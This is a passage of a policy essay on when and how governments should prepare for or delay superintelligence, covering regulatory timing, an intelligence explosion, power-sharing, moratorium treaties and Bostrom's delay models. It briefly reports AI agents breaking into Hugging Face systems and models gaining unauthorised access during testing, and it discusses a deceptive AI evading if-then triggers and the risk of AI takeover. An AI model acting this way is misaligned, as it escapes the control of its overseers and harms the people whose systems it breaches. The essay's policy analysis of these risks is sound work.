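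The nuclear powers had about a quarter of a century to make their long sequence of decisions, and Watney expects far less time for AI. He suggests shortening the process by giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting them try different approaches, or by building technical bodies outside government and attaching them later. This could speed up learning, but parallel experiments can't replace lessons that emerge only after years of use.

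### When should a government use its new powers?

A financial option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell something later. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute applies this idea to regulation in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). He argues that a government that delays regulating AI can still act when it knows more, so waiting has a value that supporters of immediate action tend to ignore. He concludes that legislators should often leave the gap between technology and law alone.

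Winter and Bullock accept much of this, but they think the government doesn't yet have the option it needs. Rinehart points to more than 500 existing federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. These may be enough to deal with a fraudulent chatbot, but it's less clear that they're enough for an AI system that only its developer's employees have used. Rinehart also thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which seems to support the testing and reporting that Winter and Bullock want.

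A made-up example shows how capacity and timing interact. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some danger is real, and that a real danger has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 100. A rule costs 10 and eliminates the danger. A year of research will reveal whether the danger is real.

A prepared government that imposes the rule today pays 10. If it waits a year and then acts only if necessary, its expected cost is lower:

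0.3 × (10 + 0.10 × 100) = 6

An unprepared government that waits a year and then needs three more to make the rule work faces four years of danger, during which the chance of disaster reaches about 34%:

0.3 × (10 + 0.34 × 100) ≈ 13

Capacity is valuable in this example because it makes waiting safer. But even the prepared government should act immediately if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 23%. It also gains nothing by waiting if the research won't settle the question, which is a serious possibility when experts interpret the same evidence using different assumptions.

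Winter and Bullock argue that governments should regulate when the need becomes clear, but they don't say what would make it clear. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that everyone will agree on when regulation has become a matter of national security. One reader replied that the harder problem is "eventually deciding when the option should actually be exercised."

The essay's closest thing to an answer is the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only after a specified event. This at least forces politicians to discuss the trigger before a crisis. But somebody has to choose the trigger, which brings back a smaller version of the prediction problem. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run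 apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which helps only if the agency is willing to act on them.

The question became practical less than five months after the essay, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention could keep up. By then, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had broken into systems at the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Google had disclosed unauthorised access by their own models during testing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article on the website of Winter and Bullock's own institute, LawAI, also describes slowing down as the sensible course.

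A reasonable person could see those incidents as the clear evidence Winter and Bullock were waiting for, or as warnings that call for better testing and security first. Their strategy doesn't settle which reading is right. Its timing is also a worry, because five months is far too short to build the capacity they describe, and a government would have to decide whether to use powers that are only partly in place.

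### Does the plan suit the industry too well?

AI companies have obvious reasons to like a plan whose first advice to governments is not to overregulate. Clark agrees with all of its recommendations and has advocated many of them. Some leading companies have asked for auditing requirements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested a larger role for CAISI.

That support doesn't show that the recommendations are bad. Safety testing can be good for both companies and the public, and Bullock argues that companies should prefer competent regulators to whatever a sudden public backlash might produce. The worry is that a legislature will carry out only half of the plan, because it can avoid overregulation by doing nothing but has to vote for money and legal powers to build capacity. If it avoids overregulation without building capacity, the outcome is the free-market approach that Winter and Bullock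 reject.

Another version of the objection is that private bodies could do the job instead. Winter and Bullock welcome private auditors and competing private regulators, but point out that the leading proposals still need a skilled government office to license and supervise them. Private companies put their shareholders first, and a group of them can't force a reckless competitor to follow its standards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf responds to Amodei's call for a slowdown by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down.

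### Could a stronger state misuse its powers?

Regulators given new powers may use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but say their measures mostly provide information and expertise, and don't "lend themselves to abuse". They add that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Clark likes the plan but is more worried about misuse, arguing that a sufficiently motivated government can use an authority much more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

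Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger that a government could use AI to entrench itself. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. A government might need those same powers in a real AI emergency. One safeguard they suggest is to let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

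Faster rulemaking can also be less democratic. An agency that skips public consultation can update its rules sooner, but citizens lose a chance to influence them. The reply is that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something worse, such as a secret crash programme to build its own AI. That comparison is fair, but it assumes that the elected branches will oversee the agencies. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence by allowing the president to fire its members at will. Expert staff are less of a check on a president who can replace their leaders.

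### Will legislatures pay for it?

Winter and Bullock report that almost nobody publicly opposes more government testing of AI. Yet they also say that a bill from one Republican and one Democratic senator to create a federal testing programme had no serious chance of passing. Watney attributes CAISI's lack of funds to inertia, other priorities and the issue's low political profile, and thinks skilled advocates can overcome all three. He may be right, but arguing for almost unlimited spending is unlikely to help if a legislature hasn't provided $84 million for a testing agency.

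More ambitious requests have also had problems. Amodei set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Eva Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Funding a testing agency is a much smaller request to make of legislators than slowing an industry, so it could still pass first, especially if its supporters keep the two proposals separate.

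## Settle early what advanced AI cannot settle later

Winter and Bullock would write most of the rules later, when governments know more. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse also think many problems can wait, because advanced AI may eventually solve them better than people can. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, is mostly about the exceptions. Some decisions will come up before superintelligence can help, and some good outcomes are possible only if people act before it arrives.

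### A century of technology in a decade

The urgency comes from a forecast about the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's potential research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Companies were expanding the computing power available for running models about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied these two rates to get their estimate. As an example of the falling cost, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

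This growth matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. The big change comes at parity, when AI contributes as much research thinking as all human researchers together. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, where the computing power used for training has stopped growing by then and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the following decade.

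Ten million times the effort does not bring ten million times the progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and they tend to make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The 0.75 represents duplicated research, and the 2.4 represents the increasing difficulty of discoveries. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times faster for a decade, effort has to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, reaching roughly 600 times its original level by the end. The conservative scenario has far more research effort than that, and in this model it produces over 300 years of progress in ten years.

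The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is weakest on physical work, because AI can't make a five-year drug trial finish in six months by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, and still find a century in a decade more likely than not. But in a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, they consider what happens if research becomes harder and harder to divide among extra workers, until progress mostly means waiting for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then give growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the roughly 15% needed, before counting the increasing difficulty of discoveries. They admit that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research can go ahead without waiting for physical experiments and trials.

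That decade starts around parity, possibly a few years later, not in 2025. Since the paper came out, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, one of the fields that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected to speed up most.

### The last century at ten times the speed

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening between 1925 and 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project begins that October, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments set up the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert,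 who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks."

The danger comes from speeding up technology without speeding up people. If people had sped up too, Kennedy would have had just as much time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent scenario in which technology develops at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

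Institutions also have timetables that faster thinking cannot shorten. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, a month's delay would span ten months of change at the ordinary pace, and the 27 months that the European coal and steel authority needed to start work would span more than 22 years of it.

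AI could help officials keep up, but MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects governments to adopt it more slowly than companies, partly because of data privacy and procurement rules. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether members of Congress could work in shifts around the clock. MacAskill doubted that this would provide nearly enough time, and they agreed that Congress would probably take too long to decide to do it.

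### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue for working only on alignment. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument is often right. For example, searching for new drugs without AI makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, because starting early helps only until then. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later.

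Their test for other problems comes down to timing. A problem can safely wait only if:

H + L < D

H is the date when good enough AI help reaches the people who have to decide. L is the lead time a solution still needs with that help. D is the date when the problem does its damage or the chance to solve it disappears. If help arrives in 2040 and a treaty still takes three years to negotiate, the treaty will be ready in 2043, in time for a problem that becomes serious in 2050 but too late for one that becomes serious in 2041.

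D comes early for attempts to seize power. A group that already controls part of a government needs less capable AI to take over than an AI acting alone would, so this danger probably arrives first. Once in power, the group would also control any superintelligence that might have restored the balance. Even excellent legal advice would come too late after a coup, so an army that automates its forces has to decide beforehand what its machines should do if the president gives an order that seems to violate the constitution, and how certain they must be before refusing.

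In other cases, the opportunity to deal with a problem ends before the problem arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers form a kind of union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. This could be a powerful check today, but it would stop working once AI can do the researchers' jobs.

Precedents can also end the chance to settle an issue. In 2025 the paper gave the example of autonomous weapons, for which countries were still setting norms that might later affect the size of their drone armies. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations this November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate". Countries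 instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. An early opportunity is much less useful if a single country can block its use. Armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, and what they do in the meantime may become the precedent.

L can stay long no matter how good the advice is. Countries may still need years to agree on a treaty, and a US senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. MacAskill and Moorhouse want responsible people in powerful positions before superintelligence arrives, because whoever holds those positions will be hard to replace during an intelligence explosion. This isn't very helpful as advice for institutions, since most voters already think they are choosing the more responsible candidate.

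Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, would instead shorten L. They want political systems that can either change constitutions and set up global arrangements much faster than treaties normally allow, or slow AI down enough for ordinary procedures to work. The first option is dangerous because a constitution that a government can change in a week is also easier for a would-be dictator to change.

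Finally, governments can bring H forward. When the paper came out, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best public AI models. Their employers could change procurement rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff now. Who gets the help matters as much as when they get it. If the president's office has superintelligent advisers and Congress doesn't, congressional oversight will be a formality. The advisers' character also matters, since a system that flatters politicians could make their decisions worse.

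### Power-sharing between rivals

The argument for early power-sharing agreements uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a "veil of ignorance". People who had to choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it would have reason to choose rules that were fair to everyone. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, so in this case the ignorance is real.

Bostrom and colleagues made this argument in a paper whose first version dates from 2016. Most people and organisations value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so they should welcome a kind of insurance that redistributes some of the gains from superintelligence. The same is probably true of power. Most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, including their own.

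MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to the United States and China, which could promise now that whichever country wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

A simple model shows how quickly the opportunity fades. Suppose that each country values a share of the future by its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. If both have an even chance of winning, each should accept any guaranteed share above 25%, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. Now suppose that one country's chance rises to 90%. It will demand at least 81%, while its rival should accept anything above 1%, so only 18% is left to bargain over. In general, if one side's chance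 of winning is p, the amount left is:

2 × p × (1 − p)

At 99%, it is about 2%. A deal is therefore possible until almost the end of the race, but the weaker side can expect less and less from it.

In the model, overconfidence on both sides could also prevent a deal today, even though the winner is still uncertain. If American and Chinese officials each think their own country has an 80% chance of winning, each side will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both.

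Enforcement is harder still. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it would be very challenging to make such promises credible, but hope that AI could help, for example by verifiably binding each country's automated forces to a treaty. That hope is in tension with their own test, because the countries have to sign early and the technology to enforce the treaty may come late. A joint project could avoid part of the problem, since neither country would win alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes MacAskill's preferred design for one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work about as well as skilled people.) He published the design as work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

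Agreements within one country look more promising. Almost all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, and courts and voters can help enforce limits on power. That agreement will be harder to get once particular people can see that they would have to give something up.

### Property in space

MacAskill and Moorhouse include space law among the priorities for governments because countries have often made temporary leads permanent by seizing land. Russia's territory grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and the country still benefits from that land. Space offers much more, since only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country or company with a short technological lead could claim enough energy and minerals in space to dominate everyone else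 without attacking anybody.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't make clear whether companies may own what they mine there. A 2015 US law allows American companies to own it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, and thought that decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for much larger claims. They suggested requiring UN approval for the use of space resources, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

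Other star systems need a different approach. They may be easy to defend, so whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse would have governments agree that nobody may send missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent, so that people can work out a fair division later with the help of superintelligence. In terms of the test, this moves D back. It is probably the best example of their approach, because the early rule is simple, requires almost nobody to give up anything today, and leaves the difficult question of how to divide the stars for later.

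A country far ahead of the others might still ignore the rule, and Bess's sanctions have the same limitation. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if a land grab clearly breaks international law, other countries are more likely to stop it while they still can.

### The legal status of digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and might deserve moral consideration, for example because it can suffer. Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, will be conscious, and their own statements may be poor evidence. Companies can make money from AI companions that seem to have feelings, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies also have reason to train AI to deny having feelings, since AI workers with no interests would have no rights.

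It seems reasonable to leave the scientific question until AI can help with it, but how to treat digital minds needs to be settled sooner. Bostrom and colleagues note that developers may create and discard large numbers of AI agents during training, so mistreatment could begin well before AI reaches human level.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards, such as requiring that any sentient digital mind be able to express its interests accurately and refuse tasks for good reasons. Some rights would have to be new, such as a right to leave for good, which would need a ban on reloading because an owner could restore a deleted mind from a saved copy. They also see a case for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and sue. But they don't want to grant as many rights as possible, and they think research should come first. Rights could make it easier for AI systems to take over,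 or could make them less likely to try by giving them a peaceful way to get what they want.

Legislatures have to settle voting rules especially early. In a town with 10,000 human voters, one digital citizen who made 10,000 copies of itself could win every election. Bostrom and colleagues see three options for a democracy with digital citizens: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. One way to remove the incentive to copy oneself for votes is to divide a single vote between the original and its copy. A legislature has to choose before it gives the vote to anyone who can be copied, because afterwards the copies could outvote any reform. Waiting to give digital minds the vote keeps its options open, but is an injustice to them if they deserve it.

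### What if nobody can align superintelligence?

All these plans assume that people will still be in charge. In the online discussion of the Forethought paper, Greg Colbourn, who was campaigning for a pause in AI development, objected that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, which would make space law and digital voting rights almost irrelevant. He called for a global moratorium.

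Moorhouse replied with a deliberately silly analogy in which a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, but that doesn't justify spending nearly the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that car crashes are unlikely. He suggested imagining instead that one partner is about to join a mission to Mars, and half of the engineers on the guest list think the spacecraft is a death trap. He thought the couple should then spend the whole budget on stopping the launch.

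Moorhouse also tried to show that the disagreement affects priorities less than it seems to. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%, and that work on takeover and work on other problems are equally tractable and neglected. The other problems matter only if there is no takeover, so the first person should consider work on them about 0.4 times (40/99) as important as the second person does. With Colbourn's 90%, the figure falls to about 0.1. The arithmetic is right, but it supports Moorhouse's conclusion only for moderate pessimists. Someone who agrees with Colbourn should put most of their effort into preventing a takeover.

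Colbourn went further and called the other work redundant, saying that the only way to avoid a takeover is not to build superintelligence. But he would allow superintelligence once people could build it safely or the world had knowingly accepted the remaining risk, and he wrote that the paper's other issues would become relevant then, so his own position doesn't quite support calling the work redundant. A moratorium would delay those issues and give institutions more time to prepare for them. Moorhouse agreed that the paper should perhaps have put more emphasis on pausing as an option.

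They also disagreed about if-then commitments. Colbourn feared that an AI might already have escaped by the time anyone confirmed the triggering event. Moorhouse accepted this objection for AI takeover, since a deceptive AI could avoid triggering the rule, but most of the rules he had in mind were for other problems. A rule triggered by the size of the space economy, for example, would be much harder to evade this way.

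### Would later rules be better?

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while everyone is uncertain, so waiting would rule them out. The paper is responding to a view it describes as widely held, that people should put off long-lasting commitments until they know more and have thought harder about their values. One reason to wait is that, even if alignment succeeds, today's legislators know less than their successors, who may have superintelligent advice.

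That answers the objection for power-sharing, but not for most other rules. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost 60 years practically unchanged, which shows that early rules can endure, but a bad rule could endure too. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges.

Governments did sign an arms agreement in 1925, the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and is still in force. It did nothing about nuclear weapons, which nobody had invented, and several countries later violated it, but few people would say that governments should have waited. A narrow ban on something clearly harmful has a good chance of remaining useful, and a much better chance than a detailed scheme for dividing up the asteroids.

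For larger commitments, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, limiting the fraction of their future resources they can stake, and providing a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. Limiting the stakes is particularly important if AI does most of the work, because people who sign away their wealth may never be able to earn it back.

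The right to cancel is more of a problem because the winner of an AI race would have a strong incentive to declare a power-sharing deal misconceived, and might be the only party strong enough to act on that opinion. A promise to share power would mean very little if the winner could review it, whereas a rule about asteroid mining can be reviewed every ten years and still work.

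## Delay superintelligence until institutions are ready

MacAskill and Moorhouse want certain agreements finished before superintelligence arrives. Delaying superintelligence is another way to meet the lead-time condition. For example, if a treaty takes twenty years to build and superintelligence is ten years away, the treaty's supporters can look for a quicker treaty or try to delay superintelligence by ten years.

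In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and well-known public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories didn't set a date or specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

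Some American legislators want to go further, with a bill unveiled in September that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause work on advanced AI until federal safeguards exist. The same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, welcomed their call but asked for practical solutions.

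A temporary ban on superintelligence gives institutions time to prepare for it. A permanent ban would mean they never face it, but they would have to enforce the ban for as long as anyone could break it.

### What a halt would involve

The best-known case for a ban is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues at the same institute explain that engineers don't write the rules by which a modern AI system behaves. An automatic process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can find a goal among them or put one in by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms.

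Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to delay superintelligence, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would ban new training runs as large as some that companies had already completed by then. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

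Inspectors could check all this because advanced AI takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would find the existing chips, track new ones, and allow groups of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored buildings.

A limit on computation would not work for long by itself, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years and only one in less than nine. The draft therefore also bans research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science but see no alternative, and they think governments could monitor the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

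The time gained from a halt depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which isn't enough time to set up even a small testing agency. They also estimated that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A delay of decades would require a global agreement.

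They admit that under a delay the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers and computers. They reply that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

### How long should it last?

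Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but it might be too short. A treaty designed for a long halt can still end early. Their possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project that would build advanced AI cautiously. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect leaders would want at least several years to address those other problems, even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

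*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to delay superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions strong enough to stop anyone from developing it during that time. In Phase 1, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between countries or rogue projects. The first controls are meant to last 20 years, so the international institutions have to be working before those controls fail. That would be tight on the 35-year calendar in the section on slow reform, where the inspection treaty comes into force in year 20 and enforcement powers arrive in year 30. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wants to start immediately. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

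Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues propose taking roughly a decade. In their scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after years of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, contrasts that decade with the single year he fears on the present course. Arrival in 2040 would be a twelve-year delay for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but only a two-year delay for someone who expects it around 2038.

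All these plans take time to set up. A halt requires inspectors, a register of chips and a treaty, which are among the institutions that governments have little time to build. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect such AI during 2027, a treaty negotiated at the usual speed will come many years too late.

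One solution is to build the halt in stages. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. *The scramble* suggests starting with a "minimum viable slapdash deal" and using the extra time to negotiate a better one. This is probably the only realistic way to start soon. A crude agreement that lasted two years could allow time to negotiate one that lasted five. But each deal has to last until the next is ready, and the first would have the weakest verification.

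### Smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most promising use of the time is to make people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they write that alignment looks solvable, but not by researchers of today's ability. Alchemists could not tell a real method of making gold from a mistaken one, and AI researchers may be just as bad at recognising a real solution to alignment. Scientists can usually survive such errors and learn from them, but an error with superintelligence could kill everyone. People somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own bad reasoning and know in advance whether an idea would work. They would also have human motives and emotions, which an AI built to do the same research might lack.

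tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, supports enhancement with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make extinction less likely. Unless today's level of intelligence happens to be ideal, raising it should therefore help. The test is weaker without a ban, because smarter people would also be better at building dangerous AI.

The main problem is the lead time. Children selected as embryos for intelligence have to grow up first, and a commenter on *New cause area* points out that someone born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If the methods take five years to develop, the children start research at 25, and they need another fifteen years to solve alignment, they would finish 45 years from now. A treatment for adults would remove the longest step, but it might never work.

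Yudkowsky and Soares call the prospects for enhancement very uncertain and recommend several other approaches. They write that enhancement is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032. They also reject pursuing it while an AI race continues, because even brilliant researchers might need decades.

Enhancing human intelligence wouldn't do much directly for parliaments or regulators, and it would add a new risk that a small group of unusually intelligent people building superintelligence might try to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares would reduce this risk by enhancing people slowly, choosing visibly altruistic ones, and employing them in a well-designed institution, which someone would also have to build during the halt.

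### Could the United States and China agree?

Toby Ord also wants to stop development, though his median date for transformative AI is more than a decade away. He prefers a moratorium, which lasts until society has a compelling reason to end it, to a pause, after which development resumes automatically. He hasn't decided what the moratorium should restrict. Governments could cap AI's abilities, limit how much they improve each year, or ration the computing power that companies use for automated AI research.

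Part of Ord's argument is about legitimacy. A few companies would be imposing a risk of extinction on everyone else, and even a 1% chance amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

Ord is fairly hopeful about a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. If AI improves gradually, he expects political leaders to see what existing systems can do and to fear for their own families and countries, whereas sceptics assume the danger will always seem as abstract to leaders as it does now. He also thinks racing is a poor alternative, because a country about to gain the power to neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons would give that rival a strong reason to attack first.

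The argument depends on gradual progress. In an intelligence explosion, leaders might see convincing evidence only a few months before superintelligence, which isn't long enough to negotiate much.

As a precedent for verification, Ord recalls that the superpowers once proved they had destroyed bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Countries could destroy AI chips in matching numbers, but inspectors would have to watch in person because chips are much harder to see from above.

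Ord thinks moral norms could help delay superintelligence. Scientists don't clone people, mainly because they think it would be wrong, and nobody has to inspect every laboratory. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because cloning never offered the profits or military power that AI does.

### The people who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts many of these deaths as a harm of delaying superintelligence, which could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it worked as intended. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

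His simplest model considers only people alive today. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone's death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

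The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and did not improve their quality of life, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom told readers in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. Waiting a few years might be better than either choice, so his next model lets the risk fall as safety research advances. It is worth waiting another year if the research reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the year's deaths cost. When the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay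 is:

(1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the answer is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The figure of 31.4 years corrects the paper's 14.3, an error found by a reader who rebuilt the model.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
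| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is neither very fast nor too slow to help. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves nothing, people die during the wait without any reduction in risk.

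Bostrom then adds complications. Most of the delays get longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if superintelligence would make life much better. The most important complication is that the speed of safety research can vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. He expects it to slow after a year or so, when the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore follow what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

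### A 35-year delay

The next calculation isn't Bostrom's, but it uses his figures and a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40. Suppose that a delay of T years removes all the risk from AI. People alive today could then expect this many more years:

40 × (1 − e^(−T/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−T/40)

The first term is the time they live during the delay, and the second is the life expectancy of those who survive it. A 35-year delay gives about 607 years. Launching immediately gives 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is lower only if the initial risk x is above about 57%. If the initial risk is 20%, launching immediately gives 1,120 years, and any delay longer than about nine years gives less, even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

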